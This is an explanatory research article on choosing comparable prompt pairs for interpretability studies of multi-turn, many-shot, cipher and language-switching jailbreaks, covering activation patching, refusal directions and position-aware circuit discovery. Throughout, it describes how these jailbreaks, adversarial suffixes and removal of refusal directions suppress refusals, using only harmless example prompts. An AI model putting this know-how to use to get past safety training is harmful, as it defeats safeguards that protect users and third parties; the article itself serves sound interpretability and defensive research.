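# Building comparable prompt sets for multi-turn, many-shot and obfuscated jailbreaks

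## What makes two prompts comparable, and why does tracing a mechanism need them?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets such a model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked directly. It changes the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The underlying request is the harmful question behind the jailbreak, stated plainly. Researchers who study how jailbreaks work want to know which part of the model's internal computation comes out differently. They often run the model on two prompts and compare the computation in each run, so what they can learn depends on which prompts they choose.

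Four families of jailbreak make that choice hard. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over several exchanges, each mild on its own. A many-shot jailbreak puts many example dialogues with compliant answers before the request. A cipher jailbreak writes the request in a code or encoding that the model can decode. A language-switching jailbreak translates the request into another language, often one that is rare in the training data. The last two count as obfuscated jailbreaks because they disguise the wording of the request.

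A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. The vector at one layer for one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token. A refusal starts when an opening such as "Sorry" gets a higher logit than one such as "Sure".

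An activation can carry several kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations reflect that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. A researcher who deletes an activation and sees the answer change learns that some of this information mattered, but not which part. Adding a second prompt that differs only in the landmark lets the researcher test for the landmark information specifically.

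### Swapping one activation

Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on a reference prompt into its run on a target prompt.

1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, untouched, and record the output.
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the stored one from the same layer and position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
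4. Measure how far the output has moved from the target's output toward the reference's.

Researchers then repeat the last two steps over many layers and positions to get a map of where the difference between the prompts sits. To put results from different prompts on one scale, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the movement:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{target}}{\text{reference} - \text{target}}$$

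Each term is the same measurement on a different run. For example, the reference could be "The capital of France is" and the target "The capital of Japan is", with the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo" as the measurement. In this example, with invented numbers, the reference run scores 6 and the target run scores −4. Patching the country's position at an early layer raises the target run's score to 3.5. The effect is (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, so that one activation restored three quarters of the gap. Patching the final position at the same layer gives −3.8, an effect of only 0.02, because attention has not yet carried the country's identity to that position. At a late layer, the final position should matter more. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which traces how models handle drug names, found this order in the medical model Meditron3, where the effect peaked at layer 4 for the last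 token of the name and at layer 25 for the last token of the prompt.

An effect can fall below 0, when a patch pushes the output further from the reference, and it can exceed 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, uses the same ratio and leaves such values unclipped. A small denominator is a more serious problem. If the reference and the target produce nearly the same output, dividing by the tiny difference between them turns noise into a large effect. *What's in a Name?* keeps only cases where the probabilities under its two most different prompts differ by more than 0.1. For a jailbreak experiment, the equivalent is to check, before including a pair, that the model refuses the direct request and answers the jailbreak.

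Refusals are harder to measure because a refusal has no single correct token. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) collects the tokens that typically open a refusal in each language and, at the first position of the answer, compares their probability with that of all other tokens. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, compare the whole distribution over the first token with the distribution from the refused request. Both measures take little compute, but they use only the first token of what may be a long answer.

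Zhang and Nanda advise against measuring a patch's effect with plain probability. In one of their experiments, the target run gave the reference's answer a probability of 0.03 on average, so a patch had almost no room to lower it, and a component that works against the answer hardly registered. Logit differences have no such floor, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that simply damages the model flattens its output, which lowers the wrong answer's score and makes the difference look better. If a patched model no longer gives the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, it may be refusing again, or the patch may have just damaged it. Reading the generated text is the way to tell.

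The direction of patching also matters. Patching activations from the refused request into the jailbreak run tests which activations are sufficient to restore the refusal. Patching from the jailbreak into the refused run tests which activations are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different answers, and the same reasoning applies to refusal. Suppose the model refuses only if components A and B are both active. Restoring A alone in the jailbreak run does nothing, because B is still off, but breaking A alone in the refused run stops the refusal. If instead either component is enough by itself, restoring A brings the refusal back, but breaking A alone does nothing, because B is still active. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

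### A pair that matches token for token

Patching relies on the phrase "the same position", which has a clear meaning only if the two prompts line up. A token-aligned pair is two prompts of equal token length in which each position plays the same role and only the tokens under study differ. The capitals example qualifies under any tokenizer that gives each of its words one token:

| Position | Reference prompt | Target prompt | Role | Activations before patching |
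|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | article | identical |
| 2 | capital | capital | the attribute in question | identical |
| 3 | of | of | preposition | identical |
| 4 | France | Japan | country | different |
| 5 | is | is | last token, where the model predicts the answer | different after attention |

The two prompts differ only at position 4. Attention in these models can't draw on later positions, so the activations at positions 1 to 3 are the same in both runs at every layer. Patching them must give an effect of 0, which is a useful check on the code.

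Equal length rules out explanations based on the amount or position of text. A model represents a token's position as well as its identity, and a longer prompt spreads attention over more tokens. If the target had five extra words before the country, the activation from position 4 would land on some other word, and a change in the output could come from the wrong word, the shifted position or the extra text. The tokens at each position must also play the same role. "France's capital city is" can also come to five tokens, but position 4 now holds "city", and putting that activation in place of "Japan" would swap a country for a common noun. The output might change, but that wouldn't show where the model represents the country.

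Researchers often get such pairs by discarding prompts that don't match. *What's in a Name?* replaces real drug names with invented ones and keeps a set only if all four versions of the prompt have the same number of tokens, both in the names and overall, which left 168 sets. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers. The prompts left after filtering are those that happen to have matching token counts, so a result on them may not hold for the rest.

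Which property an aligned pair isolates depends on what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre lets patching locate the handling of the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian locates the handling of the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the choice of attribute. Patching doesn't reveal what the two prompts share. A pair that swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden can reveal how a model tells the two leaders apart, but not the machinery for "the answer is a country", which both prompts use equally. Similarly, if a harmful and a harmless request of equal length also differ in topic, patching picks up whatever handles the topic along with whatever handles the harm.

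### Noise, swapped tokens and fixed counterfactuals

An experimenter can get a second run of equal length without writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The experimenter then restores activations from the intact run one at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, and the two methods gave different locations for the mechanisms. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, while the peak from swapped tokens was barely visible. Across settings, the peaks from noise were two to five times as high as those from swapped tokens.

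Zhang and Nanda's best evidence for why token swaps and noise give different patching results comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on intact prompts they placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. After a token swap, the heads behaved as before with the two names exchanged, but under noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads upstream of them recovered the full logit difference under swapping (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda tentatively interpret this as a sign that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, so patching partly measures the disruption caused by the noise.

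Noise does not always exaggerate peaks. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peaks, by a factor of up to four, so a researcher cannot discount noise-based results by a fixed amount. The experiments stop at models of 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Still, it is sensible to recommend swapping tokens whenever possible and considering noise where no aligned replacement exists, as is often the case with jailbreaks.

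Researchers who choose the second prompt themselves can influence the result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between methods for locating mechanisms in language models. The underlying benchmark supplies a fixed counterfactual input for every training, validation and test example, so all competitors intervene with the same second prompt. In the name-completion task, every name is a single token for every model. The faithfulness score for a proposed circuit (a subset of the model's components) has the same form as the patching effect. It is the circuit's improvement in performance over an empty circuit, divided by the full model's improvement over an empty circuit.

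The organisers' results suggest how much a specific counterfactual can help. When one fast approximation to patching used average activations as the replacement, the circuits it found for name completion in GPT-2 deviated from the full model by 0.29 (0 means no deviation). With the counterfactual prompts, the deviation fell to 0.03. However, Arad and colleagues also score the circuits with counterfactuals, which favours methods that use them to find the circuits. It is also easy to write a second prompt of the same form for the tasks they tested (names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities).

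### When groups of prompts are enough

Patching requires pairing each prompt with another. With other methods, the researcher only needs to compare the average activations of two groups of prompts, called a contrast set, without pairing individual tokens. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from an activation, is also trained on groups of prompts.

Any difference between two paired prompts is a possible cause, so the experimenter has to remove all but one. But when groups of prompts are compared, accidental differences average out as long as they are unrelated to which group a prompt belongs to. Individual harmful prompts can therefore vary in length without biasing the comparison. If the harmful prompts are longer on average, though, the comparison includes the effect of length, and adding more prompts of the same sort will not remove it.

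The groups still need a common place at which to read the activations, and the chat template provides one. It puts the same fixed tokens, called post-instruction tokens, between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer, whatever the prompt's length. Through attention, their activations can carry information from the whole request. These tokens also seem to matter for refusal. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B.

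The best-known product of a contrast set is the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose removal reduces refusals and whose addition causes them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extracted it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions by difference-in-means. For layer *l* and post-instruction position *i*,

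$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where **x** is the activation for prompt *t*. This yields one candidate vector per layer and position, and a validation set of 32 prompts of each type picks the candidate that best suppresses refusal when removed and best induces it when added, with little change to other behaviour.

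Suppose a model's activations have just two numbers, and they average (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages, (4, 0), gives a direction. Adding it to a harmless prompt's activation of (1, 3) gives (5, 3), which resembles a harmful prompt's activation. Removing the direction means deleting the part of an activation that lies along it, so (6, 3) becomes (0, 3). In symbols, with **r̂** the direction scaled to length 1, each activation **x** becomes **x** − **r̂**(**r̂**ᵀ**x**). When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, the models refused fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

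The same work includes a length control for a jailbreak that uses an adversarial suffix, a string added to a harmful request to get the model to answer it. Arditi and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with one adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction in the no-suffix and random-suffix runs, but much less with the adversarial suffix. Extra text alone therefore does not explain the drop, though the test covers only one suffix and one model.

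Difference-in-means is still in use, but the groups and positions vary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse, whereas the 2024 work contrasted harmful with harmless instructions. The 2026 paper reads activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of groups matters because harmful prompts that a model refuses differ from harmless prompts that it answers in both harm and refusal, and Zhao and colleagues argue that models represent these separately. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

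### One direction or several

Later work kept the same interventions but found that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning that a model has up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal, as does any mixture of them with non-negative weights. Perpendicular directions can still influence each other through the later layers, so they also searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together defeated refusal more often than removing the difference-in-means direction.

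Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, from unsafe requests to incomplete ones. Each direction came from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 comparison prompts. All but one of the categories drew their comparison prompts from the same harmless pool, so differences between those directions had to come from the prompts that call for refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of the directions raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmless and harmful requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing directions showed clearer differences between them. Without the safety direction, refusals of unsafe requests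 collapsed, but refusal rates stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that a model declines for other reasons, such as missing information.

So a drop along one refusal direction is good evidence that a jailbreak has weakened refusal, but the absence of a drop does not show that refusal is intact. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes partly to suppress a direction independent of the difference-in-means direction, and those suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

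## Why can multi-turn, many-shot and obfuscated jailbreaks not be matched token by token?

The pair of prompts about the capitals of France and Japan works because it meets four conditions at once:

1. Each position in one prompt has exactly one counterpart in the other, with the same role.
2. The prompts differ in one variable.
3. Both prompts are ordinary text for the model, similar to what it processed in training.
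4. The output measure means the same thing in both runs.

Multi-turn conversations, many-shot demonstrations, ciphers and translations all lack the one-to-one mapping between tokens and change more than one variable. Ciphers usually fail the other two conditions as well.

### What each condition protects against

If a researcher has no map between positions and instead adds up each component's effects over the whole prompt, a component that raises the answer's score at one position and lowers it at another can come out near zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect of this cancellation on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections between components twice, once letting opposite effects cancel across positions and once not. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, while rankings made the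 same way from different samples of the data differed by 3.9%.

Changing only one variable also limits a distortion built into patching. When a researcher overwrites one component, the rest of the model still carries information from the target prompt, and later layers combine the two. The measured effect can therefore include an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a limit on its size:

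$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \; \|\delta_B\| \; \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

δ_M is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, and δ_B is how far everything around it moves. The last factor is the curvature of the later layers, or how much their response departs from linear. For nearly identical prompts, both distances are small, so the interaction is small too.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small twice, once for each direction of patching. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On name completion, with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They did not test jailbreaks, but a direct request and a prompt with a hundred demonstrations differ much more than any of these pairs.

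For ordinary text, Zhang and Nanda set the demanding standard that the second prompt should look like another random draw from the collection that supplied the first. Even when the prompts meet this standard, a patch can create a mixture of activations that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds such mixtures across a wide range of methods and argues that some are harmless while others change what the experiment shows.

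Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately added hidden pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions produced the expected answer through them. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did not reliably identify these interventions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range, though in Qwen2.5-7B one optimised search method reached about 30% on one task. The risk therefore looks small for most patches between closely matched prompts, but these results give little reassurance about patching from plain English into a cipher, where the surrounding activations come from a very different kind of text.

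The output measure is the easiest condition to overlook. Liu and Chen's main tasks have fixed answer tokens, such as "is" and "are", so the logit difference measures the same thing in every run. They left name completion out of the tests with hidden pathways because its answers change from prompt to prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues dropped a task about years for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because those models do not produce the last two digits of a year as a single token. Both teams solved the problem by leaving out a task, but a researcher who wants to study a particular jailbreak often can't leave it out.

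### Conversations spread the cause over several turns

In a harmless conversation about Chartres cathedral, a user asks when construction began, then how long it took, and finally "Who paid for it?" The direct version of that last question is "Who paid for the cathedral at Chartres?" In the conversation, "it" gets its meaning from the earlier turns, which have no counterpart in the direct version. A multi-turn jailbreak can work the same way, with a mild last message and earlier turns that supply the rest of the request.

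Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined five successful Crescendo conversations, in which the user escalates gradually and refers back to the model's replies. They kept the final answer fixed and varied how many of the latest turns came before it. As they included more turns, a harmfulness probe tended to flag fewer of the answer's tokens. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn, but the whole history mattered, so there is no obvious single message to patch.

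The target model also wrote part of the context. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran automated attacks, in which a second model wrote the user's messages and could backtrack up to ten times. Those messages depended on the target model's earlier replies. If a researcher later edits an early user message to create a comparison, the target model would probably have replied differently, so keeping the old reply produces a conversation that would not have occurred. Generating a new reply can change hundreds of tokens. A control conversation of equal length matches the amount of text, but its turns still have different content.

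The labels that mark who wrote each turn seem to matter less. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history into a single user message, without the tags for the model's turns, the probe gave nearly identical results. With only five conversations, this is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to control the text of the replies.

The outcomes are also hard to compare. The direct request states the harmful aim, while the last message of the conversation may sound acceptable on its own. An opening such as "Sure" may therefore not mean the same thing in both replies, so the researcher has to read them in full.

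### Many-shot prompts work by accumulation

A many-shot jailbreak and the direct request may end in exactly the same words, but the shots before those words have no counterpart in the direct request. The direct request therefore has no activations that could replace those at the shots' tokens.

Adding shots changes several things at once. Anil and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of shots. Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*, shows similar curves for harmless tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Comparing a many-shot prompt with the direct request therefore measures ordinary learning from examples as well as anything specific to safety.

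In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect of harmful demonstrations builds up inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations before the same harmful request and plotted the activations at the last token, using two axes derived from isolated harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration the activations lay among the harmful prompts, and with 16 they lay on the harmless side. The activations for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay in between, in order.

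This plot fits gradual accumulation better than a single decisive shot, though a two-dimensional plot can leave out a lot. If so, patching one shot at a time may produce only small effects, even when the shots together decide the outcome.

### Ciphers and translations replace nearly every token

Here is one harmless sentence in three forms. The splits and counts are illustrative, and each real tokeniser would give its own.

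| Form | Text | Illustrative tokens | Illustrative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The library opens at nine | The · library · opens · at · nine | 5 |
| Encoded | Gur yvoenel bcraf ng avar | G · ur · y · vo · en · el · b · cr · af · ng · av · ar | 12 |
| Turkish | Kütüphane saat dokuzda açılır | Kütüp · hane · saat · dok · uz · da · açıl · ır | 8 |

The counts differ because of how a subword tokeniser builds its vocabulary. A common method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a training corpus. "Library" occurs often enough to become one token, but "Yvoenel" hardly occurs at all, so the tokeniser splits it into short fragments that are common in other words.

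The encoded sentence keeps the word order, so words can be matched but individual tokens cannot. "Library" is one token with a meaning, while "vo" is a fragment that means nothing until the model has decoded the whole word. The plain prompt requires no decoding, so any difference in activations could come from the decoding, a failure to decode, or a change in how the model handles the request. Cipher prompts may also need to explain the code, which adds text that the plain request lacks. If the model answers in code, a measure based on "Sorry" and "Sure" no longer works.

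Translating the sentence into Turkish changes its words and their order. Turkish has no word for "the", "at" becomes the ending "-da" on the word for nine, the translation adds "saat" ("hour"), and the verb moves to the end. Patching by position would put the activation for "opens" onto "saat". A translation into Hindi or Korean would also change the script.

A translation also changes how well the model understands the text. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared 18 languages in three open models and found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were well separated in languages with plenty of training data. They were less separated in languages with less data, and the separation almost vanished in Guaraní. Writing a translated prompt in a different script also made the jailbreaks much more successful in some languages and nearly useless in others.

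The measurement also changes, because a first-token measure needs a separate list of refusal openings for each language. Ifebi and colleagues instead translated answers back into English before a classifier judged them, so the result depends partly on the translation system.

### How much tokenisers inflate other languages

The usual measure is the tokenisation premium, the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number for the same content in English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies Petrov and colleagues' 2023 definition to 997 translated sentences per language. Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English under the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but fewer than half as many under that of multilingual BERT, an older model trained on many languages. Two prompts with equal token counts in one model can therefore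 have very different counts in another.

Script explains part of the gap in token counts between languages. Among languages with few speakers, those written in Latin script have token counts close to English, while many others need far more tokens. Tamasheq, a Berber language, shows the largest drop in token count when its text changes from Tifinagh, its own script, to Latin letters.

These measurements need translations of the same content. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that with unrelated texts, a difference in token count could come from topic, length or register. It also adds up all tokens before dividing, whereas the 2026 work on low-resource languages averages the ratios of individual sentences, and the two methods can give different results. If one sentence grows from 5 tokens to 10 and another from 20 to 22, the average ratio is (2 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.55, but the ratio of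 the totals is 32 / 25 = 1.28.

Even a reliable premium for a language can't be used to predict the exact token counts of a particular pair of prompts. *Inherited Weights* (2026) ran two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the same tokeniser and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15. Those figures are close enough for estimating costs, but at those rates a request of 100 English tokens becomes either 122 or 115 tokens, and a patching experiment that matches tokens by position can't accommodate a difference of seven.

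A low token count can also be misleading. *Inherited Weights* found that one tokeniser replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a single "unknown" token, so a prompt can look short because much of its content has been lost.

Chat templates cause a smaller problem because they add tokens that are easy to miscount. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measured the tokeniser of recent Claude models through a service that returns only token counts, and subtracted 7 tokens of overhead per message. An earlier draft had subtracted 8, which made the count for every sentence one token too low. An error of one token barely affects a total, but in a patching experiment it would shift every later position.

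Better training data for the tokeniser does not remove the differences in token counts between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes tokenisers trained on translated text with matching content, for seven languages that need many more tokens than others to express the same content. The training reduced this excess by a statistically significant amount, but too little to matter much.

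### Why padding does not repair the match

Adding filler to the shorter prompt can make the lengths equal, but wherever the filler goes, most positions still hold tokens with different roles. The plain sentence about the library would need seven extra tokens to match the length of its encoded form. Filler at the start moves the whole request to later positions, filler at the end separates the request from the answer, and filler in the middle breaks up the sentence.

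Cutting the longer sequence has the same weakness. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, trims the stored activations to the length of the other text and copies them across by position. The code runs without error, but sharing a position doesn't show that two tokens play the same role in their texts.

Filler also takes attention away from the request. An attention head gives each token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

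$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose one token in a five-token prompt scores 3 and the other four score 0. The token that scores 3 gets an attention weight of 20.1 / 24.1, or 0.83. Adding seven filler tokens that also score 0 lowers that weight to 0.65, and adding a thousand instead lowers it to 0.02. Real attention heads can learn to give filler lower scores, so the loss may be smaller, but a researcher can't assume it is zero.

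Long filler can change whether a model refuses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that context length changed how often several open models resisted harmful requests, even when the added text was harmless or meaningless. Their main experiments also used an adversarial instruction, so they do not isolate the effect of filler. They still show that padding cannot be assumed to be neutral, so a padded prompt is a second treatment that needs its own control.

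A mask can stop real tokens from attending to padding. If the position numbers are also corrected, the model computes exactly what it would have computed without padding. Masked padding therefore makes two sequences equally long in memory, but it cannot stand in for a missing turn, shot or word fragment.

### Where some alignment survives

Haklay and colleagues distinguish full alignment, where every position has the same meaning in all prompts, from partial alignment, where only certain roles recur. Earlier work on name completion used five such roles, including the two mentions of the subject and the last token. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) applies the idea to 40 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts. In each prompt, it picks a key token, called the semantic anchor, and counts positions from that token instead of from the start.

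Many-shot prompts can be partly aligned because their shots usually share a fixed format. The tags that open each question and answer recur in every shot, and if two prompts contain the same number of shots with equal token counts, they line up throughout. When a prompt switches language for only one phrase, as in one condition of *Minionese*, the surrounding English stays the same. If that phrase grows from two tokens to five, the tokens after it shift by three positions but keep their roles.

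The post-instruction tokens still match in every family, though after a long conversation their activations reflect much more than the last message. Kumar and Ahuja force the request's own tokens to match by repeating or skipping tokens. This makes patching possible but does not give the matched tokens the same role.

| Family | One-to-one positions | One changed variable | Ordinary text | Same output measure | What still lines up |
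|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | No, the direct request has no earlier turns | No, messages and replies both differ | Mostly, unless the researcher edits the replies | Partly, since the last message may ask something milder | The final answer, if held fixed |
| Many-shot | No, the direct request has no shots | No, the number, content and length of the shots change together | Doubtful with hundreds of dialogues in one prompt | Mostly, unless the shots impose an answer format | The request and the tags, and whole prompts if shots match in number and length |
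| Cipher | No, fragments have no plain counterpart | No, the disguise adds a decoding task | Rarely | Only if the answer comes in plain language | Whole words in some codes, and any plain text around them |
| Language switch | No, token count and word order change | No, script and competence can change too | Depends on the language | Only with a refusal measure for each language | The text around a switched phrase |

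## How can activations be swapped between prompts of different lengths?

Patching requires a rule for which reference activation goes into which target position. In a token-aligned pair, each activation goes into the same position, and *What's in a Name?* kept this rule by discarding every set of prompts with unequal token counts. That filter would exclude most jailbreaks, since a jailbreak is usually much longer than its underlying request. Researchers therefore have to choose another rule, and the meaning of a successful patch depends on their choice.

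### Matching shared text, or a single position

Text that appears word for word in both prompts is the easiest to match. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) starts a logic problem with a learned prefix, which is a series of trained vectors that can flip the model's answer. A prefix of length *m* shifts every later token by *m* positions, so token *i* of the plain prompt matches token *i* + *m* of the prefixed one. The same rule would work for the request at the end of a many-shot prompt.

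Even when tokens are matched correctly, patching only a few of them may have little effect. In one group of 24 cases in a Gemma model, copying the plain run's activations at every prompt token in one layer undid 78.6% of the prefix's effect. Copying only the activations at the last position before the answer undid 1.2%, and copying only those at the logic problem's tokens undid almost nothing. The broad patch shows that the prompt's context still matters at that layer, but not which token is responsible.

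Another option is to fix one target position and try every reference position in turn. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) runs a model once with written-out reasoning and once with a direct answer to the same question. It then copies activations from any position in the long run into the last position of the short one. Positions don't have to be matched, so the two runs can differ in length. This can show where the useful information is in the long text, but not how the model would have moved it to the last position by itself.

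### Counting a span as one position

Haklay and colleagues match parts of prompts by role. All prompts in a dataset share an ordered list of roles, called a schema, and the consecutive tokens that fill one role are called a span. For example, "war" is the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14". In another prompt, the subject is "Black Plague", and its two words count as one position.

The method scores edges, which are connections from one component of the model to another. Running a separate patch for every edge would take too long, so Haklay and colleagues estimate each effect from a gradient:

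$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here *z_u* is the output of the sending component *u* in the original run, and *z_u\** is its output in the run on the second prompt. *M* is the measure of the model's answer, such as a logit difference, and its gradient measures how much *M* changes with a small change in the input of the receiving component *v*. The product is the change in *M* that the patch would cause if the model responded linearly.

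They compute these scores on each prompt's real tokens, then add up all the scores that belong to the same pair of spans and average over the dataset *D*:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

The set *f_x(e)* contains all the token-level edges in prompt *x* that run between the two spans. Suppose an edge leaving "war" scores 0.6 in one prompt, and the matching edges leaving "Black" and "Plague" score −0.1 and 0.5 in another. The first prompt contributes 0.6 and the second contributes the sum of its two edges, 0.4, so the edge from the subject span scores their average, 0.5.

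Scoring each position separately prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. It also prevents an edge with small effects at many positions from outranking one with a large effect at a single position, which can happen when scores are summed over the whole prompt. On name completion in GPT-2 small, summing over positions changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different data sample changed 3.6%.

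Haklay and colleagues build a circuit by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit. They then map the circuit back onto each prompt's tokens, switch off everything else and check whether the model still produces the same token. Circuits with positions needed far fewer edges to match the full model than circuits without positions, both on name completion in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B and on a gender-bias task in Llama. On a task about years in GPT-2 small, the circuits with positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges.

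Where the spans begin and end affects the result. For the task about years, a language model writing the schema without help put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When given a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the model under study, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. The small circuits found using the single span were less faithful.

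The automated labelling worked well on these tasks, though results varied between runs. In the best of three runs per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied the schema validly to at least 92% of prompts, meaning that every token had one label and the labels came in the right order. In the worst run, it did so for 48%. The prompts were short sentences, mostly from templates, and a free-flowing conversation would be harder to label.

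### What a schema for a jailbreak would have to assume

Haklay and colleagues use schemas to pool results from many prompts. The swap itself still takes place between two prompts of the same structure, or it uses average activations. Patching a direct request into a jailbreak needs more, because the two prompts in the pair have different lengths. The conversation about Chartres cathedral shows how far a schema would get:

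| Role | Direct question | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| First question and reply | (empty) | When did construction begin? + reply |
| Second question and reply | (empty) | How long did it take? + reply |
| What the user wants to know | Who paid for | Who paid for |
| Building | the cathedral at Chartres | it |
| Template tokens before the answer | present | present |

Matching by role helps in the row for the building, because no rule based on position would pair "it" with "the cathedral at Chartres". But the researcher must still decide how to fit the activations of several tokens into the position of one. They could use the activation of the span's last token or the average over the span, though an average can be a mixture that no real prompt would produce.

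The empty rows are a harder problem because the direct question contains nothing that could fill them. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran into this problem with harmless demonstrations. One group of attention heads writes to positions inside the examples, so Wessel could not test that group on a prompt without examples. A schema for multi-turn jailbreaks works better for comparing two conversations than for comparing a conversation with a direct request.

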